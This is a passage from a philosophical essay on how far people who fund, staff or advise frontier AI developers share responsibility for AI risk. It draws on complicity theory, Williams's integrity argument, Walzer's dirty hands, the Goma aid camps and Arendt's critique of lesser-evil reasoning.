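A rule consequentialist could propose a more flexible rule, such as supporting the most careful developer only while others press ahead. But if everyone accepted this rule, they might all still build dangerous AI, each justifying it by what the others were doing, even though nobody building it would also be consistent with the rule. Parfit describes similar coordination problems, in which two people each do the best they can given what the other does and still miss the best outcome. He thinks they should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to. Someone who supports a careful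 company because others are pressing ahead should therefore also press for an agreement under which all the companies would stop.

Immanuel Kant's test of a principle is whether one could will that everyone act on it. The principle "I will work for a company that may kill everyone, provided that someone else would take the job" seems to fail. If everyone adopted it, the company could fill every post with people who dislike what it does and consider themselves replaceable.

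But the result depends on how one describes the principle. Glover reports David Lyons's argument that if the description includes everything that affects the consequences, such as what other people will actually do, the test gives the same answer as asking about a single act. Parfit likewise says that he could rationally will that nobody contribute to a good cause when they know that their own contribution would make no difference. The Kantian test is most useful for exposing a circular excuse. If a hundred reluctant engineers each take a job because one of the others would, together they create the replacements they all cite. The excuse is not circular if the replacements would be enthusiasts who never worried about the danger.

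Some decision theories offer a third way to think about policies. Under evidential decision theory, a supporter should treat her choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were settling what everyone who uses the same reasoning will do. On either theory, she may have to count other people's choices as well as the effects of her own.

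This can change the numbers a good deal. In the worked example, suppose that of the 90 percent that other people would have replaced, 60 points would have come from people who reason as the supporter does and will refuse if she refuses. If nobody else fills the gap, only 30 percent gets replaced, and the expected deaths that depend on her choice rise from 41,000 to

0.7 × 410,000 = 287,000

If the company lowers the risk, a joint refusal would instead lead to 287,000 deaths. Considering correlated choices increases the number of lives at stake but does not show whether the company is a good one.

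The main objection to all three kinds of policy reasoning is that reckless rivals do not follow the same policy. An executive who dismisses the risk of extinction won't close his laboratory because a worried researcher has resigned from another one. If there are enough executives like him, they may fill the gap that worried people leave. Conscientious people should therefore judge a policy by what would happen if only they adopted it. In the first example about a careful company, the total risk was 20 percent if the company stayed out of the race and 17 percent if it joined. The risk would be lower still if everyone stopped, but conscientious people cannot bring that about simply by refusing to take part.

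Thinking about policies is still useful because it shows effects that are easy to miss when judging one act at a time. Each decision to back DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic may have seemed like a small improvement to the field at the time. But together these decisions helped to create a crowded field in which another careful company could seem necessary. Anyone asked to support the next company should consider how it is likely to affect the case for starting yet another.

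### Difference and responsibility

Making a small contribution is a different excuse from being replaceable. If a contribution is too small to have any real chance of affecting what a company does, the supporter bears very little responsibility, unless she has joined a group that does wrong together, like the torturers. If a large contribution is replaceable, the supporter may also make little difference, but she has still done the work or supplied the money, just as a hired killer is still a murderer even if the client could have hired someone else.

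This agrees with Gardner's view that help can implicate someone even if the principal did not need it. Lepora and Goodin hold that replaceability makes a contribution less central, which reduces the supporter's share of the blame without removing it. A supporter whom others would fully replace can therefore be responsible without making a causal difference, and one whom others would only partly replace still makes some difference.

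Replaceability matters more as part of a justification. A safety researcher who takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone careless, and uses it to prevent a dangerous release, can say that people are safer because she was there. But she has to show what she did differently, because if she did only what the other candidate would have done, his availability gives her no reason to have taken the job.

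## How responsibility is shared among many supporters

A large AI developer has thousands of supporters, and if it causes a catastrophe, each can blame all the others. Responsibility is shared when several agents bear it for one outcome. Some people think each agent bears a fraction of it, while others think each may bear it in full.

### Dividing the blame

Sverdlik (1987), in *Collective Responsibility*, imagines someone who wants to push an enemy's car off a ledge into a lake. He can't move it alone, so he recruits three willing passers-by, and the four of them push it in. Sverdlik thinks each is responsible for the destruction of the whole car, rather than for a quarter of the damage, because all four aimed at that result and helped to bring it about. This doesn't make any of them responsible for another's pushing.

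Dividing responsibility would also have the odd result that the four could cut their own shares from a quarter to a hundredth each by inviting 96 friends to push as well. Michael Zimmerman traces the mistake to picturing responsibility as a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. The four can, however, divide the cost of compensation. Together they owe the owner one car, and if one of them pays for it, the other three should each pay him back a quarter.

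Ludwig (2019) goes further in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, arguing that when a group causes a harm together, each member is as much to blame as if she had caused it alone, however small or unnecessary her part. In one of his cases, an aquarium pays ten men a dollar for every bucket of water they pour into a tank. They work separately, but each notices that a toddler has fallen in and will drown when the tank is full. They keep pouring, and Ludwig thinks each is fully to blame for the death. But if twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, he holds each responsible only for her own $1,000, because the loss is just the sum of twenty thefts. Glover's bandits are like these looters, so it makes sense to hold each of them responsible for one lunch. Extinction is more like the drowning, since no supporter causes a separate part of it.

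On this view, someone who knowingly bought ten shares in a company that then killed everyone would be as much to blame as if she had done it alone, which is hard to believe. *Who Is Responsible* defends the same idea by comparing reliance on an accomplice to reliance on gravity when pushing someone off a cliff. The comparison explains why having accomplices is no excuse, but it doesn't show that the size of a contribution is irrelevant. Suppose one gunman's bullet is enough to kill his victim, while a second gunman's victim dies only because another bullet hits him at the same moment. The gunmen may be equally wicked, but the second gunman's shot was only part of what killed his victim. That would be true even if the other bullet came from a gun that fell off a shelf, so the difference doesn't depend on having someone to share the blame with.

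A supporter's responsibility depends on what she contributed, what she knew and how freely she acted. Other people can reduce it only by changing one of these, for example by making her contribution less necessary. Everyone's responsibility does not have to add up to a fixed total.

### The charge against Anthropic's backers

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported new researchers through the AI Safety Camp programme, published a long case against Anthropic's founders. He argued that they had acted as moderate accelerationists, speeding up AI while giving flawed reasons for thinking this made it safer, and that people worried about AI had made a mistake in backing them.

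Much of Ellen's evidence concerns what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Ellen relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to enlarge its models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use ten thousand chips at once, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. In January 2020 a majority of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on how models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks the paper drew competitors' attention to the benefits of enlarging models faster.

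Ellen rejects three justifications for this work. The first is that somebody else would soon have done it. He replies that Google's leaders held back from large investments until ChatGPT alarmed them, and he guesses that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years. The second is that a lead would give careful researchers time to make the models safe, but OpenAI soon turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, apparently against Amodei's wishes. The third is that using the available chips early would prevent a more sudden jump later. He objects that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more.

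He also blames the backers. He says a $30 million philanthropic grant helped OpenAI survive and reassured researchers who had doubts about it. The same community then backed Anthropic, which by 2023 was pitching investors on a model ten times more capable than the best available at the time.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, and that the essay was one-sided and uncharitable. The employee said they would have quit and spoken out years earlier if the essay were right, but that they had no time for a detailed answer. Another commenter defended the founders' strategy, arguing that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and any delay is less significant. An early investor added that Anthropic would have raised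 as much money without him.

The employee knows things that outsiders don't, but also has a stake in the company and named few specific errors. Ellen admitted that his analysis was not balanced, and that people outside the safety community had also led the work on GPT. The founders' names are on the published papers, so there is little doubt that they helped make models larger. Ellen's weakest claim, that AI would otherwise have arrived years later, is a guess about what several companies would have done.

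Even if he is right, most of his evidence is about eight people, and he says that staff who joined later may not be responsible for any of it. In 2021 the backers could read the papers, though not Hao's account of the arguments inside OpenAI. Anyone funding the new company to slow AI development had good reason to ask its founders how fast they intended to develop it.

### Can a community be to blame?

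Blaming the community as a whole would be simpler, if a community can deserve blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, because they form beliefs and aims and act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), they think such a group is to blame if the matter was serious, the group knew it was doing wrong, and it had control over what it did.

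Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open and sank, killing nearly 200 people. Ships had sailed with open doors before, but the company's internal communication was so poor that prosecutors could not prove its senior staff knew. The case against seven employees collapsed. It seems wrong to conclude that nobody was responsible, so Pettit blames the company.

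The usual objection is that a group can control things only through its members. List and Pettit answer that control can exist at both levels, and that it is no more mysterious in groups than in individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this still doesn't explain what a group's control consists of. Ludwig worries, more practically, that blaming a company but none of its members gives nobody a reason to behave differently. This is too strong, because a court can fine a company, which gives its owners a reason to act differently. But the ferry company's managers could have fixed its reporting system years earlier, and blaming the company should not excuse them.

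A frontier developer has a board, a budget and written policies, so it can itself be to blame as an agent. To judge whether a group is an agent, the philosopher Peter French looks for procedures for choosing what to do, enforced standards of conduct, and defined roles that carry powers. The people who funded, staffed and recommended AI companies have forums, conferences and friends in common, but nobody can make decisions for them all or expel a member, so together they are not organised enough to be an agent. Some organisations among them are, including foundations and career advice charities, and each can be responsible for its own decisions.

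Virginia Held thinks that unorganised people can sometimes be to blame together. Three strangers pass a man trapped under a beam that they could lift only by cooperating, but they walk on and he dies. Held would consider them responsible for failing to form a group that could act. Sverdlik objects that one of the three may have been reading a book and never noticed the man, in which case it would be unfair to blame him along with the other two.

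Lifting the beam is also obviously right, while informed people disagree about whether backing Anthropic was a mistake. Held's answer is that when people can't tell what they should do together, they may be to blame for not setting up a way to decide. Gunnar Björnsson even argues that people who don't know of each other's existence can be jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls. AI companies' early backers were much better placed to act together, since many knew each other and, after DeepMind and OpenAI, had reason to expect that a company's promises might weaken as it grew. If they made no serious attempt to agree on how to check the next company's promises, those with the money or standing to start that effort are to blame for its absence, even if Anthropic deserved their support.

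Larry May spreads responsibility more widely still, arguing in *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) that people share responsibility for harms their communities do even when they take no direct part. Someone who holds racist attitudes but never hurts anyone, for example, helps create a climate in which racist violence is more likely. If Ellen is right, the AI safety community shared an attitude of this kind, because it was ready to accept rapid scaling by people it trusted. One commenter on Ellen's essay had posted on the same forum and gone to an event or two, but had never been a central member, and felt relieved to have had no part in the race. For May, the commenter would still share responsibility if they had encouraged the same attitude.

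Critics object that this kind of responsibility extends to things people don't control. It would be absurd to hold someone who argued against Anthropic from the beginning responsible for its investors' choice because she belonged to the same community. May's argument works better if it applies only to people who shared the attitude and could have questioned it. *There Should Not Be Shame in Sharing Responsibility* (Oakberg, 2016) also criticises May's reliance on shame. Shame often makes people hide their mistakes or leave, and a community that may have backed the wrong company needs members who will say so.

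### Advisers and followers

Some members of a loose community bear much more responsibility than others. Joel Feinberg would judge them by their initiative, their authority and the importance of what they did, among other things. By this standard, a prominent figure whose advice many people followed usually bears more responsibility than any one of them. Her opinion influenced more money or more careers, she often had better information, and she may have known that people were relying on her. Such knowledge matters most, because someone who offers guidance to strangers, as 80,000 Hours does with its job recommendations, has done more than someone who writes a private opinion that others happen to copy.

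An adviser's responsibility for recommending a company does not reduce the responsibility of those who follow her advice. If she recklessly recommends the company and a researcher recklessly trusts her, neither can use the other as an excuse.

Supporters who only deferred to someone else's judgment often bear less responsibility. Most of us rely on experts for nearly everything we know, and a 22-year-old graduate cannot assess every argument about AI alignment. If she relied on an adviser, she has a good excuse if she had reason to trust him and saw no warning signs. Her excuse is weaker if she knew that he owned shares in the company or was close to its founders, and weaker still after five years in the field, when she could have checked for herself. She also has less reason to defer on moral questions than on technical ones. An expert may know better than she does how likely a model is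 to escape control, but has no special authority on whether she may help to expose other people to that danger. She also cannot excuse herself as someone born into a nation might, because people choose to join the community and can leave it.

Deference can also make a group more likely to be wrong. Suppose nine people each have a 70 percent chance of judging a company correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, which roughly triples the chance of a shared mistake. Outsiders may still take the agreement of nine people as strong evidence. The eight could prevent that by admitting they have not looked into the matter. If the ninth knows they are copying her, she should explain her reasons and say how unsure she is.

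### What people owe now

So far the question has been who is to blame for decisions already taken. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong way to approach many injustices, because they result from huge numbers of people following accepted rules. Her best-known example is the sweatshop. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such an injustice shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they are not to blame. How much each person should do, and what, depends on four things, which apply to the AI community roughly as follows:

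- Power is the ability to influence what happens. Large funders, senior researchers and well-known advisers have the most.
- Privilege means benefiting from the present arrangement. It covers staff and shareholders whom AI has made rich, including those who did nothing wrong.
- Interest means having something to gain from change. Everyone at risk has this, so the people most worried about AI cannot leave the work entirely to its builders.
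- Collective ability is the capacity to act through groups that already exist. The community's forums, conferences and foundations make it easier to organise than most groups of strangers.

Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to the book that this lets people off too easily. She argues that someone who had a responsibility to act and never did is to blame once the time for acting has passed. Nussbaum is surely right. An adviser who decides in 2026 that she misjudged a company may deserve little blame for her original advice, but she will deserve more if she says nothing for the next three years. Young's model also doesn't suit people who did something specifically wrong. An investor who hid a company's plans from other backers is still to blame for that, even if he promises to campaign for better rules.

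The duties are fairly ordinary. A researcher who encouraged a friend to join a developer, and has since changed her mind, should tell the friend. Someone who vouched for the company in public should correct herself where the same readers will see it. People who profited can help pay to repair the harm the company has done. An innocent follower may have some of these duties too, since her friend is just as badly informed whether or not the bad advice was her fault.

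These duties have limits, because a person can take part in only so many causes and some members have very little influence. But few of the duties depend on settling who was right about 2021. Ellen ended by asking how the community could get better at judging where companies are heading and at holding their leaders to account. The employee who rejected Ellen's account of the history could help with this without accepting any part of that account.

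## Clean hands, integrity and dirty hands

Some people would refuse to work for a dangerous AI developer even if they knew that refusing would make things slightly worse. They want clean hands, which means taking no part in wrongdoing, whatever the consequences. Consequentialists find this hard to accept, since they think a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. The best-known defence of such refusals is Bernard Williams's, which uses the example of a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons.

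### George and the laboratory

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Williams (1973) describes George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's poor health limits what he can do, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is offering to help George partly because this rival alarms him.

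Glover's scientist could say only that someone else would do the same work, whereas George would slow it down by taking the job. A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams traces this answer to the idea of negative responsibility, that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses and his rival speeds up the research, George is responsible for the speedup.

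Williams's objection concerns what he calls commitments, the causes and convictions around which people build their lives. A utilitarian would expect George to set aside his opposition to these weapons because another man's enthusiasm for them changes the calculation of consequences. Williams thinks this demand is absurd and calls it an attack on George's integrity, since George would no longer be acting on his own convictions. The objection does not depend on how miserable the job would make George. A utilitarian would regard that misery as irrational, because by utilitarian standards George would have done nothing wrong.

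Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but he doesn't think integrity should always take priority. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he thinks nobody can establish this from utilitarian considerations alone.

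Williams says that his argument does not by itself solve either dilemma, and he leaves open why the line between one's own acts and other people's matters less for Jim than for George. One possible reason he suggests is that a powerful objection to killing people may be largely an objection to their being killed, which would give Jim a strong reason to shoot. Another is that the villagers are standing in front of Jim, while the people George might protect are hypothetical or far away.

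### The same offer from an AI company

Suppose a frontier developer offers a job to a safety researcher who fears what it is building. Her case resembles George's, except that he can do good only by being worse at weapons research than his rival, whereas she does more good the better she is at her job, at least if her methods make models safer. She is more like a chemist whom the laboratory hires to stop germs from escaping, who helps it stay open but doesn't make weapons. The engineer who trains the developer's next model is much closer to George.

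The researcher also can't rely on George's simple comparison between two candidates. If George refuses, a zealot gets his post, but the researcher's post would probably go to another safety researcher, who may be a little less able but is unlikely to want a catastrophe. The reckless people she worries about mostly work for other companies, and whether her refusal helps them depends on the whole argument about careful developers.

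On the other hand, far more is at stake. A researcher who lowered the risk of extinction by only one in 100 million would save 82 lives in expectation, more than four times as many as Jim could. This makes her refusal harder to defend than George's. The people she might save are real, though scattered across the world, and they include her.

But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams discusses only choices where refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse. He also accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more likely its good result has to be. Neither the researcher nor the engineer has this certainty, and the engineer needs it more than the researcher does.

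Integrity can also count in favour of accepting. George is committed to opposing the weapons, so the job goes against his commitment. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe may find that her commitment leads her to a job at a developer. Joe Carlsmith, who believes that no private company should impose such a risk, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Someone who had spent those years campaigning to stop frontier development would have to give up much more of what she stood for to take the same job. Williams's argument therefore doesn't lead to the same conclusion for every worried researcher.

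### Is refusal self-indulgent?

A critic may say that people who refuse such jobs care more about their own purity than about anyone they could have helped. Williams takes this charge seriously but thinks it has force only if it identifies a particular motive. A man is self-indulgent rather than generous when he thinks about his own generosity instead of the person who needs help. Williams's example is someone who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde.

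Utilitarians can be self-indulgent in the same way. A man who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general welfare may care mainly about being a virtuous utilitarian. A researcher may join an AI company because she enjoys thinking of herself as one of the few people who can save the world.

Williams argues that when someone says evil may come, but "not through me", her words do not express a motive at all, although she does seem to be thinking about herself. She may be afraid of contamination, which can be cowardly, or too proud to let other people's threats decide what she does, or she may simply object strongly to the act. In his view, integrity isn't a motive either, because people who have it act on whatever they care about most deeply, which is usually something other than their integrity.

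This is a good answer to the charge, but it defends only the motive. A researcher who refuses because the company endangers her neighbours is thinking about them, but she may still be mistaken about what would protect them. What she does next can help show her motive. She probably cares about the danger if she takes a lower salary to work on AI regulation, but the critic may have been right if she loses interest once nobody can associate her with the company.

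Pete Buth and colleagues make a similar charge about aid organisations that fear becoming complicit in the wrongs of warlords or governments. They argue that this fear can stifle debate and encourage "moral narcissism", in which aid workers attend to their image as good people at the expense of those who need them. Walker and London (2018), in *Weight(s) of complicity*, reply that ignoring complicity can also foster moral narcissism. They distinguish the dangers to other people, to an organisation's integrity and to public trust in it. They doubt that there is a single best way to weigh these dangers, and suggest that it may be better to have a variety of organisations that weigh them differently.

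The suggestion applies well to AI safety. If everyone who feared AI joined a developer, governments would have few experts to consult whose income did not depend on one, and if they all stayed away, nobody working at the developers would share their fears. A researcher can therefore refuse a job without thinking that everyone else should refuse it, and her refusal may be more useful when others accept.

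### Right and still guilty

Jim may do the right thing by shooting, but it would be strange if he felt afterwards that he had nothing to answer for. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, calls such cases "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Someone has dirty hands if she does wrong in order to do what is best overall.

In Walzer's main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the bombs will explode within a day. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks that this may be exactly the right thing to do, and that the politician is still guilty of a moral crime. In Walzer's view, he should know that he is guilty and show it, because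 otherwise nobody could distinguish him from a politician who had no objection to torture.

Walzer thinks voters want a person with scruples to make such decisions. People sometimes defend Anthropic in a similar way, saying that if somebody must build dangerous AI, it should be somebody who fears it. But the fear matters only if it changes what the company does.

Walzer also describes the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blanks, so that none of them knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the trick harmlessly spares innocent men some pain. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, his belief can't be morally serious. The same applies to an engineer who thinks her company is endangering everyone and takes comfort in not knowing whether her own work will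 matter.

Guilt can also become a performance. Walzer discusses the sociologist Max Weber's tragic hero, who does terrible things for good ends and suffers for them ever after. Because this hero decides for himself how much to suffer, observers may suspect him of hypocrisy. Walzer prefers the idea that a particular wrong calls for a particular penance, and that someone who has done the penance can have clean hands again. He finds an exaggerated form of this idea in Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who kill a tyrant's official and accept execution for it. By this standard, an executive who tells interviewers how badly he sleeps while his shares rise in value has done no penance.

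### The charge of contradiction

Calling an act both right and wrong sounds contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports that the philosopher Kai Nielsen calls the idea a conceptual confusion. In his view, a person who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and if she does, she has done nothing wrong, even if she feels guilty.

The usual reply is that a justified wrong still leaves something owed, which philosophers call a moral remainder. It may include regret, an explanation or repair. Walzer notes that Robert Nozick thought a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. The politician can have made the right choice and still have wronged the prisoner, because what he should have done is a separate question from what he now owes. A surgeon who amputates a patient's leg to save his life owes him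 no apology, but the politician owes something to the man whose torture he ordered, because that man gained nothing from it.

This reply makes dirty hands less mysterious than Walzer wanted. He thinks the politician commits a real crime, whereas a moral remainder requires only a pro tanto wrong, meaning an act that is wrong in some respect even if it is justified overall. The weaker version is easier to believe, and it still explains why Nielsen's account is incomplete. If the politician owed nothing after choosing the lesser evil, the prisoner would have no more claim on him than a stranger has.

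The term "dirty hands" may not suit most supporters of an AI developer. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein says that aid workers whose supplies end up helping killers have "spattered hands", because other people do the harm and the workers do not intend it. That term fits a developer's safety researcher better. The engineer who trains a dangerous model and the executive who decides to release it do have dirty hands.

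### Abstain, join or join with regret

Suppose the researcher has the offer in front of her and believes that, on balance, taking the job would reduce the danger a little.

The researcher may refuse. Walzer thinks that politicians have no right to keep their hands clean, but that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things. He compares this right to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. The researcher has made no promise to the public that would take it away. But she should admit that refusing may leave other people worse off, just as the relatives of the dead villagers could truthfully tell Jim that he might have saved those who died.

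If she agrees with Nielsen, she should accept and feel no guilt, provided that she has estimated the benefits carefully. This attitude is healthy in one way, since remorse doesn't help the people at risk and a guilty researcher may work badly. But after a few years she may stop noticing the harm, because she has already decided that she isn't to blame for it.

If she agrees with Walzer, she may accept, but she then has to act as someone who is helping to do a wrong. She shouldn't tell recruits that the company has a right to gamble with their lives, and she should support laws that would make it compensate people it harms. The encyclopedia adds that anyone who pleads necessity also has a duty to try to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary. A politician who has to continue an unjust war for a time, so that the army can withdraw safely, should also change the policies that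 led to it. A supporter who blames competition therefore has another reason to press for an agreement to stop.

Acknowledging the wrong doesn't make up for a lack of results. Victor Tadros argues that a person may join an unjust war to make the army fight with more restraint. The encyclopedia objects that a single recruit could hardly restrain an army enough to outweigh what the army would make him do. A junior engineer who hopes to make a large company more cautious should take that objection seriously, however much she regrets the work.

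Walzer's answer seems best for people who build or release dangerous models, because they impose a risk on others who never agreed to it. It would require too much guilt of a researcher whose methods mainly make models safer, because her wrong is small. She owes little penance, but she does owe people honesty about where she works and why.

### When everyone's survival is at stake

Deontologists call a duty not to treat people in certain ways a constraint. Absolutists hold that some constraints may never be violated, but their list is usually short and includes acts such as murder and torture. Working for a risky company is not on it, so even an absolutist could take the job. Most other deontologists think that constraints may be violated when enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a constraint that holds only up to a point a threshold constraint.

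Walzer later set his own threshold for dirty hands very high. He argued that the danger of a Nazi victory justified Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, although deliberately killing civilians remained gravely immoral. Once that danger had receded, he thought the bombing was simply wrong. In later work, he held that nothing less than the death of a community could justify dirty hands, and the only greater loss he could imagine was the destruction of humanity.

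Extinction would surely pass any such threshold, but a supporter deals in probabilities. In the earlier example, the careful company caused 5 points of risk itself and reduced its rival's share from 20 points to 12, so the ratio of danger prevented to danger caused was

(20 − 12) / 5 = 1.6

Suppose a constraint against endangering people requires one to prevent at least twice as much danger as one causes. The company fails this test, even though it makes everyone safer. It would pass if it cut its chance of causing a catastrophe when it wins the race from 10 percent to 8, because it would then cause only 4 percentage points of risk. But if the constraint disappears once the stakes pass some threshold, only the total risk matters, and 17 percent is better than 20. The three-point difference amounts to 246 million expected deaths, which is hard to dismiss as too small to count.

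Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Larry Alexander's worry that such thresholds are arbitrary additions made to save deontology from counterexamples. If a person may kill one to save a thousand, it is hard to explain why she may not do it to save 999. This is a difficulty for the theory, though it matters less when eight billion lives are at stake.

Another reply is that survival doesn't justify everything. Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen, wrote in her diary about arguing with a professor who held that morality did not apply in the camp because survival came first. She rejected this as betraying one's principles to save one's own life. Her answer is admirable, but she was talking about her own life. A researcher who could reduce the danger to everyone but refuses is also risking the lives of people who may not share her principles.

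Constraints on taking part no longer hold when everyone's survival is at stake, but this exception is harder to apply to someone who supports an AI company. The British bombers did not themselves threaten to destroy Britain, whereas a careful AI company adds to the danger it is meant to reduce. If it makes its rivals hurry so much that the total risk rises, the same emergency becomes an overwhelming reason not to take part. A supporter who appeals to an emergency therefore needs better evidence than usual that her help will reduce the danger.

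## Harm reduction and working from within

Someone who takes a job at a developer she fears usually says that she can make it less dangerous from the inside. Harm reduction means taking part in a harmful activity in order to make it less harmful. For a safety researcher, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer will go on building dangerous models whether or not she works there.
2. If she works there, the models will be less dangerous.
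3. She has no better way to reduce the danger.
4. The good she does outweighs the help she gives the developer.

A company worth over a trillion dollars would plausibly carry on without one recruit. This is less plausible for a founder or an early investor, whose involvement may determine whether the company exists. The harm-reduction argument also requires that the developer would move at much the same speed without the person, because a slower company is less dangerous.

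To support the second premise, she has to name something she would change, such as a test the company would otherwise skip, and explain why the next candidate wouldn't change it too. A general hope of improving the culture is hard to check. For the third, she should compare the job with the best one she could get elsewhere, perhaps at a government institute or a campaign group, rather than with not working. For the last, she has to count everything the company gains from her, including how her reputation reassures recruits and officials.

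### The camps around Goma

In about a hundred days in 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When Tutsi-led rebels took power, the defeated army fled abroad among some two million refugees and took control of their camps. In July cholera reached the camp at Goma, in what was then Zaire. Lepora and Goodin report that it killed more than 80,000 of the 850,000 refugees there in ten days.

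In the Rwandan refugee camps, aid workers could reach the sick only by dealing with the killers. The UN refugee agency asked for lists of people who needed food, and the militia leaders who drew them up used them to divert the food. When the agency hired 300 people to improve security, it let the camp leader choose them. In November, according to MSF's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2026), the aid groups in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the refugees, but the appeal failed. MSF adds that the leaders used some camps as bases from which they planned to reconquer Rwanda and complete the genocide. The agencies had to choose between strengthening these men and abandoning people in distress. Most kept working, according to *The Use and Abuse of Refugees in Zaire*.

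Lepora and Goodin think the main wrong in the camps was the militias' use of refugees as human shields. The agencies did not commit it, but they gave the militias supplies and recognition and knew, or should have known, how the militias would use both. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." Lepora and Goodin don't think this describes the organisations, which could clearly see what was happening. They conclude that the agencies were complicit but not necessarily wrong to stay. Medical help at the height of the epidemic did enough good to justify the complicity, but an agency should refuse to take part when the harm it contributes to would overwhelm the benefit of its aid.

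This seems right, and it means the same work can be justified in July and unjustified in December. During the epidemic, patients would have died within days without treatment, and intravenous drips had little military use. Once the worst had passed, the agencies' supplies did more to sustain the camps, which could hardly have lasted as military bases without food from outside. The agencies could then no longer assume that the harm would continue without them. A researcher who joins a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people already use is like a doctor in July, but if she stays for ten years, she needs a justification other than having once fixed that flaw.

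The agencies were also responsible for help they could have withheld while still treating the sick. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies' most essential contribution was setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians. Similarly, a researcher who can do her safety work without appearing in the company's recruitment videos should stay out of them.

Lepora and Goodin judge the agencies mainly by consequences, because every option at Goma, including leaving, was wrong in some way. An AI researcher, by contrast, can usually turn down a developer's offer and study AI safety at a university without abandoning anyone in her care, so she can't excuse her choice by saying that all her options were bad.

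### Arendt and the officials who stayed

After the Second World War, many German officials said they had stayed in their posts under the Nazis to prevent something worse. They accused people who had withdrawn from public life of thinking only of their own souls. Hannah Arendt rejects this defence in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*.

Arendt argues that people who choose a lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil", and that the Nazi regime exploited this weakness. It introduced measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also objects to the idea that officials merely obeyed. Adults who obey a government support it, she says, because no leader can accomplish anything without help. If enough people had withdrawn their support, even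 without rebelling, the regime could not have functioned. She concedes that staying in office might have made political sense for people who tried to overthrow Hitler early on, but the officials who used the lesser-evil argument were generally not conspirators.

Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests her view on two lawyers who stayed in their posts in Nazi Germany. He insists that he is comparing the dilemma of whether to stay, not the crimes, and any comparison with AI companies has the same limit. Bernhard Lösener, a committed Nazi, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought to narrow their definition of who counted as a Jew. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. As a legal adviser in military intelligence, he tried to make the army obey international law, and once argued alone against 25 colleagues. The Nazis executed him in 1945.

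Luban thinks that both men saved lives and that neither lost his principles in the way Arendt predicted. But he doubts much of what Lösener said about his own success. Lösener claimed to have talked Himmler into sparing 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, though Himmler may have had other reasons. Lösener also assumed that a fanatic would replace him, although his superior was partly on his side. His legal battles took up only part of his ten years in the job, and he said little about the rest.

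Luban concludes that Arendt is too stark, because very few people will go home when she tells them to, and someone who stays can sometimes do real good. His two cases show that this is possible but not that it is likely, since he chose two notable men who had a claim to have succeeded, and much of the evidence about Lösener comes from Lösener. Luban thinks staying is right only for people who keep resisting and who have allies and some room to manoeuvre. He agrees with Arendt that anyone else should leave.

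He also describes what James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". An official stays silent today to keep his influence for a more important argument, and does the same when that argument comes. A safety researcher could easily fall into this trap by accepting a shortened test for one model so that the product team will listen to her about the next one, which is more dangerous and even more urgent. Each compromise may look sensible on its own, and she doesn't need to become a worse person to make it.

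### Joe Carlsmith's decision

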